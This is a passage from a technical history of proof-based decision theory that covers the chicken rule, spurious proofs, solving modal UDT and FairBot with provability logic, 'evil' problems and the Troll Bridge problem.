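When the first values are 1 and 2, A chooses correctly but still relies on a spurious proof. PA proves that A does not take $5, and A records a payoff of 1 for that action. With 20 and 7, A records both true payoffs, although 7 is less than the 10 it could receive. Taking $5 cannot dominate taking $10 here, because its true payoff is below 7.

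The most obvious search order is one of the worst. If payoffs are whole numbers from 0 upwards, an agent might test 0, 1, 2 and so on for every action. All the first values are then 0, and because the last action in the list wins ties, it dominates all the others. A takes it whatever the payoffs are. In Newcomb's problem, if taking both boxes is the last action, A does so and receives $1,000.

### Testing the highest value first

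The ∞ in the table stands for a value higher than any possible payoff. U never returns it, so PA can prove "A()=a → U()=∞" only by refuting A()=a. If PA refuted an action, A would record ∞ for it and then return an action whose recorded value is ∞. PA would have refuted that action too, so PA would be unsound. This is another form of the chicken rule, except that A finishes its search before acting.

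The theorem gives the same result. No true payoff is larger than ∞, so no action dominates another. A safe action has to dominate every action above it, so no action can be above it, and A takes the best action. If the possible payoffs have a maximum, A can test that first instead of ∞. This is why the best-to-worst search described in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) needs no separate chicken rule.

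Benson-Tilsen's corollary is that no other choice of first values guarantees the best action if A's designer knows only the list of actions and the set of possible payoffs. Let aᵢ be the action with the lowest first value, fᵢ, and suppose that some possible payoff y is higher than fᵢ. Another action aₖ may have y as its true payoff, uₖ. Then aₖ dominates aᵢ, because both uₖ and fₖ are higher than fᵢ, and A will never take aᵢ, however large aᵢ's true payoff is. The designer can rule this out only by making the lowest first value at least as high as every possible payoff.

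The last step requires that uᵢ can be larger than uₖ, which is always possible if payoffs have no upper limit. If payoffs have an upper limit, there can be small exceptions. For example, if there are two actions and the only possible payoffs are 0 and 1, A also chooses correctly when it tests 1 first for the first action and 0 first for the second, because the second action wins ties.

The corollary applies only to oracle agents that record the first utility they find for each action. It does not show that every successful agent must play chicken, and Slepnev's bounded agent of 2010 resists spurious proofs without doing so. The corollary also concerns only guarantees that hold for all payoffs. A designer who knows that the payoffs are 5 and 10 can choose 1 and 2 as first values and get the right result, but then the agent has little left to work out.

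### Would an agent delete the chicken rule?

Benson-Tilsen describes his result as "some small evidence" that agents may have to cripple their self-knowledge if they know every logical consequence of their beliefs. He did not regard it as a vindication of the chicken rule. Whether an agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own source code is a question of reflective consistency. Demski discusses the general form of this question in *Understanding Trust*. Researchers call results about whether an agent's properties survive as it changes over time tiling theorems. Demski considers a decision theory "in some sense inconsistent" if it recommends switching to a different one.

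Benson-Tilsen leaves the question open for the chicken rule, but his theorem helps to explain why it is difficult. Suppose an agent that reasons in PA must choose between two successors to face the 5-and-10 problem, one with the chicken rule and one without it. The candidate without the rule tests 1 first for $5 and 0 first for $10, and PA proves that it takes $5. As with the 2011 agent, PA does not prove what the candidate with the rule does, so the agent may be unable to prove that this candidate is better. If the candidate without the rule tests 2 first for $10 instead, PA proves that it takes $10, and the agent loses nothing by choosing it.

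Even if a UDT agent would keep the rule, that would not show that the rule is good, because the agent would be judging it by its own way of evaluating consequences. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with an agent that follows causal decision theory and is about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Before the copy exists, the agent calculates that it will receive 1 if it stays as it is and 2 if it rewrites itself to cooperate, so it rewrites itself. If its first chance to rewrite itself comes after the copying, it has the same preferences and faces the same game, but it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own and sees no reason to change.

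### Agents that use probabilities

Benson-Tilsen's other reservation is that the chicken rule is hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. In one such version of UDT, the agent has a probability distribution over complete theories of the world. It evaluates a policy by calculating the expected utility conditional on "my algorithm always follows this policy". If the agent knows too much about its own beliefs, it may be able to deduce that it will not follow some policy, and so give that condition probability 0. The expected utility is then normally undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by 0.

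The obvious counterpart of the chicken rule is to immediately take any action that has probability 0. But in a framework that Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2013, this may ensure only that the action's probability is infinitesimal, meaning greater than 0 but smaller than every positive fraction.

An agent can also misjudge an action that has a positive probability. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays disrupt its hardware. The best action has a positive probability, so its expected utility is well defined. But when the agent assumes that it takes this action, it infers that cosmic rays have damaged it and that it should pay a large sum to be reset. The best action may therefore look worse than the poor one, because the calculation includes the action's causes as well as its effects.

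Benson-Tilsen saw these difficulties as a reason to study logical uncertainty, the problem of how to reason without yet knowing everything that follows from one's beliefs. An agent that could reason this way might be able to consider what would happen if its own computation had a different result, without first having to make the result unprovable.

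## 2013 to 2015: computing the oracle agent's choice with provability logic

Benson-Tilsen's theorem gives a way to predict, without using an oracle, what one type of oracle agent will do. Provability logic makes this possible for many more agents and problems. The method translates the agent and universe programs into formulas, then mechanically finds the action that satisfies both. Researchers at a MIRI workshop in April 2013 used it to study programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in 2014 Slepnev and Fallenstein applied it to the halting-oracle model.

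### The rules of GL and its fixed points

Gödel–Löb provability logic (GL) describes how statements about provability relate to each other, regardless of their other content. Its formulas contain variables such as p and q, the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false), the usual connectives and the box. GL has no quantifiers, so it cannot express "for every number n".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the axioms as all the tautologies of ordinary propositional logic, together with all formulas of these two forms:

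- □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q)
- □(□P → P) → □P, which is Löb's theorem written as a formula

There are two rules. From P and P → Q we may infer Q, and from P we may infer □P.

These few principles are enough to derive everything that PA can prove about its own provability in this language. GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence that results from replacing the formula's variables with sentences of arithmetic. *A primer on provability logic* therefore recommends showing that GL proves a formula by arguing about PA. Unlike PA, GL is decidable, which means that a program can always determine whether GL proves a given formula.

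Describing an agent that reasons about its own action leads to an equation with the same variable on both sides, such as p ↔ ¬□p. Some equations of this kind have no solution, like p ↔ ¬p, and some have more than one, like p ↔ p. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that neither problem arises when p is modalized, meaning that it occurs only inside boxes on the right-hand side. There is then a formula B, called the fixed point, that does not contain p and that GL proves is a solution. Any two such formulas are provably equivalent. The theorem also covers systems of equations with several variables.

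If the equations contain no other variables, we can solve them with a table. Let PA+1 be PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent" (the system called PA⁺ in Nisan's proofs), let PA+2 be PA+1 with the added axiom "PA+1 is consistent", and so on. Row 0 describes the case where PA is inconsistent, row 1 the case where PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, row 2 the case where PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not, and so on. We fill in the table using a rule from the possible-worlds semantics of GL, which says that □P is true in a row if P is true in all earlier rows. Row 0 has no earlier rows, so every boxed statement is true there, which matches the fact that an inconsistent PA proves everything.

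For p ↔ ¬□p, the table begins like this:

| Row | □p | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false |
| 1 | false | true |
| 2 | false | true |

All later rows are the same as row 2, so p is false only when PA is inconsistent, and the fixed point is ¬□⊥. Here p is Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent both to its own unprovability and to the consistency of PA.

The method always works, because a modalized variable depends only on earlier rows. A boxed statement can change only once, from true to false, so the table eventually stops changing. If PA is sound, all the systems PA+n are consistent, and the final values are the true ones. PA proves a statement if it is true in every row of the table, and PA+n proves it if it is true from row n onwards.

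### FairBot against FairBot

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied players that can read each other's source code. Earlier authors had proposed a program, here called CliqueBot, that cooperates only if its opponent's source code is identical to its own. CliqueBot is safe, but it defects against a copy of itself whose code differs trivially. FairBot instead cooperates if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with FairBot, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

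When two FairBots meet, it might seem that they could equally well both cooperate or both defect. Let a mean that the first cooperates and b that the second does. Their programs give these equations:

- a ↔ □b
- b ↔ □a

In row 0 both boxes are true, so both players cooperate. Both boxes are then true in row 1 and every later row. The FairBots therefore cooperate, and PA proves that they do.

The same result follows from Löb's theorem, as Slepnev first showed. If PA proves a ∧ b, it proves both a and b, and each FairBot cooperates in response to the proof that the other cooperates. So PA proves □(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b), and by Löb's theorem it proves a ∧ b. This proof doesn't require the players to be copies. The two FairBots may be written in different programming languages, and one may even search for proofs in PA+1 while the other uses PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent".

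FairBot is therefore much less fragile than the oracle agents in Karl's example, which failed to act because they checked their actions in different orders. But FairBot doesn't compare payoffs. Its designer decided in advance that it should cooperate whenever this is safe. It cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although FairBot would gain by defecting.

Barasz and colleagues built PrudentBot to correct this. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot. Its second search needs the stronger system because FairBot cooperates with DefectBot in row 0 of the table, where every search succeeds, and defects in every later row. PA+1 can therefore prove that FairBot defects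 against DefectBot, but PA cannot.

### An action that influences an arithmetical fact

Slepnev's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, which the Alignment Forum dates 2017 although its comments are from 2014, applies the same logic to a single agent. Let a mean that the agent acts and o that a good outcome occurs. The agent acts if PA proves that acting leads to the good outcome:

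a ↔ □(a → o)

Slepnev solved this equation for four versions of o:

| The outcome o | Fixed point for a | Does the agent act? | Is the outcome good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| always true | ⊤ | yes | yes |
| always false | □⊥ | no | no |
| true if the agent acts | ⊤ | yes | yes |
| true if the agent does not act | □⊥ | no | yes |

The good outcome occurs whenever it is possible. In the last case the agent does nothing because it finds no proof in favour of acting. This happens to be the right choice, but the agent doesn't prove that refraining is better.

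Both a and o are fixed sentences of arithmetic, so nothing causes o in the ordinary sense, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does not cause 2 + 2 = 4. Slepnev called the connection between a and o logical causality. Demski commented that the name overstated the method's scope. To him, it suggested a way to reason about any false mathematical assumption, such as π being 3, but the method covers only assumptions about what the agent does.

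### From an oracle program to its formula

Fallenstein's tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to obtain such equations from programs. In its first example, the universe pays 10 for action 1 and 5 for anything else. Slightly shortened, the programs are these:

```
def U():
    return 10 if A() == 1 else 5

def A():
    if PA proves "A()=1 → U()=10":
        return 1
    return 2
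```

A needs a halting oracle for its proof search, but we can work out its choice without one:

1. From the code of U, PA proves that U()=10 if and only if A()=1.
2. From the code of A, PA proves that A()=1 if and only if □[A()=1 → U()=10].
3. Write a for "A()=1" and u for "U()=10". The equations are u ↔ a and a ↔ □(a → u).
4. Replacing u with a gives a ↔ □(a → a).
5. PA proves a → a, so the box is true and the fixed point is ⊤.

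A therefore returns 1 and receives 10. The last step relies on the uniqueness of fixed points. Barasz and colleagues show that uniqueness holds for sentences of arithmetic as well as for formulas of GL, so it applies to "A()=1", which stands for a long sentence of arithmetic that describes a program and its oracle calls. Since "A()=1" and ⊤ satisfy the same equation, PA proves that they are equivalent.

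U may run A, so a can appear outside a box in U's equation. A cannot run U and can only check what PA proves about it, so u appears only inside boxes in A's equation. Substituting U's equation into A's therefore puts a inside boxes, so the fixed-point theorem applies.

With more actions and outcomes, each action and each outcome has its own variable, and exactly one variable of each type is true. Suppose there are m actions and n outcomes, and the agent asks the oracle about every statement of the form "if I take action i, the outcome is j". There are m × n such questions, so the number of possible answer patterns is finite. With two actions and two outcomes, for example, there are four questions and 16 patterns. For each pattern, we can run the rest of the agent's program to see which action it returns. The formula for action i joins all the patterns that lead to i with "or". This formula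 is usually long, but a program can write it.

### What can now be computed

If there are finitely many actions and outcomes, and the universe can be expressed in GL, an ordinary program can compute what the oracle agent will do. The same program works for all such agents and universes, and always finishes. This is a stronger result than having a separate program for each case, which is trivial because A returns a single value in any given U, and a one-line program can print that value.

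The restriction to universes that GL can express matters because U might give a payoff of 10 for action 1 only if some unrelated program halts. GL has no formula for this condition in general, and a program that could predict the payoff for every such U would solve the halting problem.

Deciding whether GL proves an arbitrary formula is PSPACE-complete, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The memory required grows polynomially with the length of the formula, but the known methods can take exponential time. Solving the agents' equations is easier because they leave no variables open. If there are k different boxed statements, the table stops changing by row k.

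Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, who co-wrote the Prisoner's Dilemma paper, had written a Haskell program to check its examples. In February 2015 Fallenstein and Soares extended this program to agents that face decision problems. They tried a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor puts a million dollars in a box if and only if it can prove in PA that the agent will take one box. According to the program, the agent takes its default action. Fallenstein and Soares thought they had proved a different result on a whiteboard. They checked their proof again, found a mistake, and then proved by hand that the program's result was correct.

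The method doesn't extend to infinitely many outcomes. To find out whether PA proves any utility at all for an action, the agent would have to ask about infinitely many boxed statements, and a formula of GL can contain only finitely many. The argument that the table must settle also fails, because there would always be more statements that could change. GL with quantifiers could express the agent's question, but quantified provability logic is undecidable, according to the Alignment Forum's page on provability logic.

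Demski raised this problem in his comments on Slepnev's post. Ordinary chance causes no difficulty in principle, because an outcome can stand for an expected utility. But an agent that doesn't know which of all possible programs is its universe has infinitely many expected utilities to consider. Demski suggested a time-limited search for lower bounds on expected utility. Like Karl's similar repair of January 2012, this requires someone to choose the time limit.

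### Modal UDT

In later work on these formulas, the usual agent is modal UDT, which needs at least one action and a finite list of outcomes in order of preference. As an oracle program it looks like this:

```
def A():
    for each outcome u, from best to worst:
        for each action a, in order:
            if PA proves "A()=a → U()=u":
                return a
    return the default action
```

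Slepnev's version collects all the provable statements and then picks the action with the best outcome, which leads to the same choice.

Unlike the 2011 agent, modal UDT has no separate chicken rule. Slepnev said he no longer remembered why they had needed one. Fallenstein guessed that in 2011 nobody had thought of searching for several utilities per action, since the original agent looks for only one.

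The order of the search serves the same purpose as the rule, as in the best-to-worst search that Soares and Fallenstein describe. If PA refutes any action, A acts on a proof that its action leads to the best outcome. If PA is also sound, A gets that outcome.

Slepnev originally wrote that spurious proofs could not occur in this model. Fallenstein corrected him with an example like the 5-and-10 problem. Suppose the agent checks $10 before $5. PA proves that taking $10 leads to a payoff of 10, so the agent takes $10. PA can prove that the agent will do this, so it can also prove that the agent doesn't take $5, and therefore that taking $5 leads to 10. That proof is spurious, but the agent already has the best outcome. As Fallenstein put it, either the agent obtains the highest possible outcome or it finds no spurious proofs.

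If the agent checks $5 first, it still takes $10, but PA can no longer prove this. The agent first asks whether taking $5 leads to 10. In row 0 every search succeeds, so it takes $5 and receives 5. In all later rows the answer is no, because the statement is false in row 0. The agent then asks whether taking $10 leads to 10, and takes $10. Row 0 is the only exception, so PA+1 proves that the agent takes $10. Row 0 is the same case in which the 2011 agent would act on the chicken rule.

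### A strong enough system for every fair problem

Modal UDT can still fail if PA is too weak to prove what each action leads to. In late 2014 Fallenstein proved that a stronger system always solves this for fair problems.

The theorem uses a strict definition of fairness. A decision problem is a universe with a space for an agent. It is provably fair if GL proves that any two agents that take the same action in it receive the same outcome. Every problem in whose formulas the agent's action appears only outside boxes meets this condition. A problem may fail it if the payoff depends on whether PA can prove what the agent does, because PA may prove this for one agent but not for another that takes the same action.

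**Theorem.** For every provably fair problem that can be expressed in GL and has finitely many actions and outcomes, there is a number N such that, for every n ≥ N, modal UDT obtains the best outcome available to any agent if it searches for proofs in PA+n.

The proof assumes that PA is sound, which makes every PA+n sound too:

1. Because the problem is fair, each action has one true outcome. For each action, consider a simple agent that always takes it. The statement that this agent receives the action's true outcome is a formula of GL without variables.
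2. The table for each of these formulas eventually settles at "true". Choose N so that all of them have settled by row N. PA+n then proves all of them if n is at least N.
3. By fairness, PA+n also proves that if modal UDT takes an action, it receives that action's true outcome.
4. Modal UDT's search therefore succeeds by the time it reaches the best outcome that any action yields.
5. If it succeeded earlier, modal UDT would act on a proof that its action leads to something better. Since PA+n is sound, modal UDT would receive an outcome that no action yields, which is impossible.

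In Fallenstein's first version, the agent's system was PA with an added axiom that listed the true outcomes of all the actions. This makes the result look almost trivial, since the agent is simply told the answer. Fallenstein and Herreshoff then noticed that axioms about consistency are enough, because all true formulas of this type become provable somewhere in the sequence PA+n. These axioms don't mention the problem. Fallenstein also checked that the theorem holds for a version of the agent with an explicit chicken rule. (The idea began with a similar theorem for proofs of limited length, which Fallenstein had proved with Soares and Kenny Easwaran.)

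A suitable N is easy to find for any particular problem. If the problem's formulas contain k different boxed statements, N = k is enough, because the table stops changing by row k. But someone outside the agent has to count them. Modal UDT's formula refers to the universe only by its outcomes, so the agent cannot inspect the problem and choose a system to match.

### The problem that every agent fails

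The LessWrong user drnickbone had earlier argued that for every decision theory there is a fair problem on which that theory does badly and a simple alternative does well. Fallenstein expressed this argument in GL and called the problems "evil".

Every decision theory T that GL can express has an evil problem, which gives the second-best outcome to an agent that takes the action T would take in that same problem, and the best outcome to an agent that takes any other action. This definition is circular, but T refers to the universe only inside boxes, so the fixed-point theorem guarantees that T has a definite action here. The problem is provably fair because the outcome depends only on which action an agent takes, not on whether it uses T. T gets the second-best outcome, while a program that always takes some other action gets the best.

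The table shows what happens to modal UDT with PA when there are two actions:

| Row | Why modal UDT stops searching | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | every search succeeds, beginning with "action 1 leads to the best outcome" | 1 |
| 1 | "action 2 leads to the best outcome" is provable, because the agent did not take action 2 in row 0 | 2 |
| 2 and later | "action 1 leads to the second-best outcome" is provable | 1 |

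So the agent takes action 1 and receives the second-best outcome. PA cannot prove that the agent takes action 1, because this is false in row 1, but PA+2 can. In the same problem, modal UDT with PA+2 can therefore prove that action 2 leads to the best outcome, so it takes action 2.

This is consistent with the theorem because the choice of proof system can depend on the problem. Once the problem is fixed, some system in the sequence is strong enough for it, and so are all the later ones. But no single system is enough for all fair problems, because someone can construct an evil problem for modal UDT with any given system. For example, modal UDT with PA+2 succeeds in the problem built around PA but fails in the one built around PA+2. A still stronger system would succeed there, but would have its own evil problem.

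Changing systems during the search does not help the agent either. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes an "escalating" version of the agent that moves to the next system in the sequence whenever a search fails. Its later searches can take into account that the earlier ones found nothing. But GL can express the escalating agent too, so this agent also has an evil problem.

It is debatable how much of a criticism this is. One commenter argued that the other agent beats T only because it knows what T will do and T does not, and that T could do just as well with the same information. Christiano suggested a stronger theorem based on a similar idea, and Fallenstein proved it. On any provably fair problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival decision theory that GL can express, provided that modal UDT's proof system is sound and proves which action the rival takes and what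 outcome it receives. Because the problem is provably fair, modal UDT can prove that it would get the same outcome by taking the rival's action, and it takes a different action only if its search finds a proof of an outcome at least as good.

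## 2015 to 2019: wrong answers about untaken actions

The results about modal UDT compare it with other agents facing the same problem, but do not show whether it is right about the actions it rejects. In 2015 Fallenstein described a problem in which PA proves exactly one outcome for each action. Modal UDT picks the action with the better proven outcome, but the choice still seems wrong.

### Models of PA as hypothetical worlds

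PA proves a statement exactly when the statement is true in every model of PA. So if an oracle agent finds a proof of "A()=a → U()=u", then U returns u in every model in which A returns a. Fallenstein therefore reads the agent as using models of PA as its hypothetical worlds and judging an action by all the models in which it takes that action. If A does not take the action, these worlds are impossible, because arithmetic fixes what A returns. Soares and Fallenstein call such impossible suppositions counterpossibles.

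The chicken rule ensures that every action has at least one model of PA in which A takes it. Otherwise, PA would prove that A does not take the action, and A would take it. The rule also constrains these models. Suppose PA proves one utility for each action, and consider a model in which the rule does not take effect. The real proofs about utilities exist in this model too, because ordinary numbers code them and every model contains the ordinary numbers. The model cannot contain a "proof" of a second utility for any action, because it would then also contain a "proof" that A does not take that action, and the rule would take effect. So A compares the same utilities as in reality and makes the same choice.

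A can therefore take a different action only in models where the chicken rule makes it do so. In these models, A takes the action because it is "provable" that A does not take it.

This is harmless in the 5-and-10 problem. A takes the $5 only in worlds where PA "proves" that it doesn't, but U still pays $5 in those worlds. In Karl's example, the same worlds caused trouble because the opponent also behaved differently in them. Fallenstein's example has the same problem without an opponent, because the payoff itself depends on what is provable.

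### A problem with a better action that the agent rejects

There are two actions and three outcomes. Action 2 always gives the middle outcome. Action 1 gives the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it gives the worst. Write a₁ and a₂ for the actions and P₁, P₂ and P₃ for the outcomes from best to worst:

- P₁ ↔ a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁
- P₂ ↔ a₂
- P₃ ↔ a₁ ∧ □¬a₁

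If PA is sound, it never proves that an agent will not take an action that the agent does take, so any agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome. For example, if an agent is hard-wired to take action 1, PA could refute "this agent takes action 1" only if PA were inconsistent.

Modal UDT with PA takes action 2. The proof applies Löb's theorem to the statement "if the agent takes action 1, PA proves that it does not".

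1. Suppose PA proves X. By the definition of the problem, PA then also proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome.
2. Suppose also that the agent takes action 1. PA proves that action 2 leads to the middle outcome, so the agent's search stops there at the latest. The agent must therefore have found a proof that action 1 leads to the best outcome or to the middle one.
3. PA has now proved two different outcomes for action 1, so it proves that the agent does not take action 1.
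4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if PA proves X, then X is true. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves X.

If the agent took action 1, PA would therefore have proved that it didn't, which is impossible if PA is sound. The agent takes action 2 and gets the middle outcome. It also has a proof that action 1 leads to the worst outcome. In the table used for modal UDT, the agent takes action 1 only in row 0, where PA is inconsistent.

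The order in which the agent tests its actions makes no difference to this result, but a stronger proof system does. Fallenstein first claims that modal UDT fails here even with a stronger system, and later that the proof covers only PA. The second claim is correct, because modal UDT with PA+1 takes action 1. Suppose PA proved that this agent does not take action 1. PA+1 would then prove that if the agent takes action 1, it gets the best outcome, because the "if" part is refuted. The agent looks for that proof first, so it would take action 1. PA could verify all this and would also prove that the agent takes action 1, so PA would be inconsistent. This argument can be carried out in PA+1, which has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so PA+1 proves that the worst outcome does not occur. The agent therefore takes action 1 and gets the best outcome.

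A similar problem that refers to provability in PA+1 defeats this stronger agent, just as each version of modal UDT has its own evil problem. The evil problems are provably fair, but Fallenstein correctly suspected that this one is not. In row 1 of the table, the hard-wired agent and an agent that takes action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise both take action 1, but only the hard-wired agent gets the best outcome. GL therefore cannot prove that agents that take the same action always get the same outcome.

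### Why nothing signals the error

Modal UDT often fails because PA is too weak to settle what an action leads to. Fallenstein had tried to separate such failures from real answers in *Third-person counterfactuals* (2015), which asks what would have happened if some other agent had acted differently. By its definition, an action leads to an outcome if PA proves that the action implies the outcome and doesn't prove that the agent won't take the action. If PA proves that the agent won't take the action, no model of PA has the agent taking it, and the definition gives no answer. The definition also gives no answer if the outcome differs between models in which the agent takes the action, a case Fallenstein calls an ambiguous counterfactual.

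This definition handles the program that always returns Low, for which the best-to-worst search recommended Med because of a spurious proof. PA proves that the program does not return Med, so the definition gives no answer about Med. The definition also signals a problem when the good outcome follows action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if PA is inconsistent. PA cannot prove which outcome action 1 leads to, so there is no reason to expect an agent that uses PA to choose well.

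Fallenstein calls the agent and universe "fully informative" when every action leads to some outcome. Modal UDT then always chooses the action that, by this definition, leads to the best outcome. The new example is fully informative because PA proves that action 2 leads to the middle outcome and that action 1 leads to the worst, and it refutes neither action. Modal UDT's choice therefore counts as optimal under the test.

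*Third-person counterfactuals* also explains why the earlier optimality theorem did not reveal this problem. That theorem is about whether a different agent would have done better in the same position, a question that Fallenstein and colleagues chose because it looked easier to analyse. The question of whether the same agent would have done better with a different action seems to matter more. Evil problems are less worrying by this second standard, because if an agent had returned a different action in its own evil problem, the problem would have changed too, and the agent would still have received the second-best outcome. In the new example, the answer to the second question seems wrong.

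### Troll Bridge

Later discussion mostly uses a related problem that Sam Eisenstat devised. Demski presented it as a story in *Troll Bridge* (2019). An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent can also stay off the bridge and take a worse route. In the first version, the troll checks whether PA is consistent:

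```
def U():
    if A() == cross:
        if PA is inconsistent: return -10
        return 10
    return 0
```

PA is consistent, so an agent hard-wired to cross receives 10. Let A be the modal UDT agent that uses PA and tests crossing before not crossing, and let X be the statement "A()=cross → U()=−10".

1. Suppose PA proves X, and A crosses.
2. PA proves that not crossing yields 0, so A crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or that it yields 0.
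3. Either result conflicts with X, so PA also proves that A does not cross.
4. PA then proves that crossing yields 10, because it has refuted the "if" part. A looks for this proof first, so PA can prove that A crosses. PA is therefore inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and U returns −10.
6. So if PA proves X, then X is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

A therefore stays off the bridge and receives 0, with a proof that the bridge would have blown up. (Demski's own version applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general, but proving the whole implication first avoids the difficulty.)

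As in Fallenstein's example, the agent takes the better action only in models where PA is inconsistent, and the payoff is bad in exactly those models. But the payoff in Fallenstein's example depends on what PA proves about the agent, while the payoff here depends only on whether PA is consistent, so Step 4 depends on the order of A's search. If A tests not crossing first, it doesn't cross in row 0. In every row where it does cross, PA is consistent, so PA proves that crossing yields 10, and A crosses safely.

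The commenter who raised the point about Löb's theorem had earlier objected that the argument depends on such details of the agent's code. Demski replied that whether an agent behaves sensibly should not depend on them, and that the troll can be changed to match the agent. Fallenstein's condition is one such change, because it works against modal UDT regardless of which action the agent tests first.

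Eisenstat's original, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, avoids the issue with a simpler agent. It takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2, which always yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. PA proves that action 1 yields 0, so the agent takes action 2.

This version also works without an oracle. Suppose the agent searches only proofs up to length n. PA still has a short proof that action 1 yields 0, and its length grows only logarithmically with n. PA can also prove that action 1 yields 10, with a proof that simulates the agent and shows that it takes action 2. That proof must be longer than n, since the agent would otherwise have found it and taken action 1. Garrabrant had conjectured that when PA proves two conflicting consequences of an action, the one with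 the much shorter proof is the real counterfactual consequence. Here the shorter proof is for the answer that seems wrong, that action 1 yields 0.

### Is the agent's reasoning defective?

Demski criticises the first agent for being certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed. He thinks it should be uncertain, and that it reasons as though its action could control whether PA is consistent. He does not criticise it for staying off the bridge, since crossing is safe only if PA is consistent, and an agent that acts only on proofs in PA cannot establish that.

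Eisenstat locates the error in the step from "the agent takes action 1" to "its proof search succeeded". The search causes the action, so this step reasons from effect to cause. The step is logically valid, but when people ask what an action would lead to, they normally keep its causes fixed and consider only its effects. For ordinary causes, a standard way to do this is to draw a diagram of causes and effects and cut the links that lead into the action. Eisenstat concludes that logical facts have no good equivalent yet.

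Demski compares the problem to the smoking lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. That theory evaluates an action by what the agent would expect after learning that it had taken the action. In the objection, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. The theory still seems to advise against smoking, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. A proof-searching agent likewise adds "I cross" to what it knows and works out what follows, including about its own logic.

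Some readers of *Troll Bridge* accepted this reasoning. One argued that the agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea. That would amount to proving its own consistency, and a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so the bridge would blow up and the agent should stay off it. Another commenter thought the agent's conclusion was right for an observer who knows its code and sees it step onto the bridge, but not for the agent while it is deciding.

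Demski answered the first reader with an example from chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. But the player reasons that only poor players move their queens into danger, and that a poor player would make a mistake before the checkmate, so the player rejects the move. In the discussion that followed, Demski accepted that a foolish-looking move can be evidence that later moves will be foolish too. But he objected to rejecting a move as foolish when the only reason to expect a bad result is that making the move would show the player to be foolish. He was unsure whether the proof-searching agent makes this mistake, but thought an agent reasoning with probabilities clearly does.

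That agent is certain of everything PA proves and chooses the action with the highest expected utility, staying off the bridge in a tie. It also follows a chicken rule, which makes it take any action to which it assigns probability 0. The troll now blows up the bridge only if this rule makes the agent cross. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses. The agent is certain that crossing yields −10, and staying off yields 0, so only the chicken rule can have made it cross. The troll then blows up the bridge, so crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent does not cross.

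Even if an explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, the agent would still give up a gain of 10, however unlikely it considers an inconsistency in its logic. This is much stronger evidence against the agent's reasoning than the original problem, because an agent that can weigh risks no longer has a good reason to stay off the bridge. Demski says that an agent using a logical inductor and occasional random exploration also fails if the troll punishes exploration too. The agent may cross successfully for a long time, then find the proof and stop. He does not give the details.

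### Is the problem unfair?

Some of these problems punish an agent for its reasoning rather than its actions. The probabilistic version does, because its payoff depends on which rule made the agent cross. Fallenstein's example does too, at least under the strict definition of provable fairness. But the first version of Troll Bridge is provably fair, because its payoff depends only on the action and on whether PA is consistent. The optimality theorem therefore applies to it, and modal UDT with PA+1 crosses the bridge because PA+1 proves that PA is consistent. The same agent would not cross if the troll checked the consistency of PA+1 instead.

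According to Demski, some defenders of proof-based decision theory call Troll Bridge unfair for a different reason. They think it makes sense for the agent to treat its action as controlling whether PA is consistent. On that view, crossing would be a mistake for this agent, so the problem doesn't expose any error. Demski agrees that whether Troll Bridge counts against these agents depends almost entirely on whether it is reasonable to attribute that control to them.

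In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski proposes two tests for whether a troll problem reveals a real fault. First, the agent must fail regardless of its initial beliefs. A troll that punishes random exploration can keep a simple trial-and-error learner from crossing, but one that starts out optimistic enough about the bridge will cross and keep crossing. Second, it must still seem that the agent could cross safely. If the troll also punishes every agent that has no record of successful crossings, no agent can build one, and refusing to cross is reasonable. He thinks the original Troll Bridge passes both tests.

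### Whether to keep the chicken rule

In Troll Bridge, the chicken rule creates the worlds in which the better action looks bad, but designers need the rule, or something equivalent, to exclude spurious proofs. Demski warns against simply dropping the rule, since spurious proofs are a much more common problem. He also considers the possibility that Troll Bridge is too hard and that agents will always be vulnerable to it.

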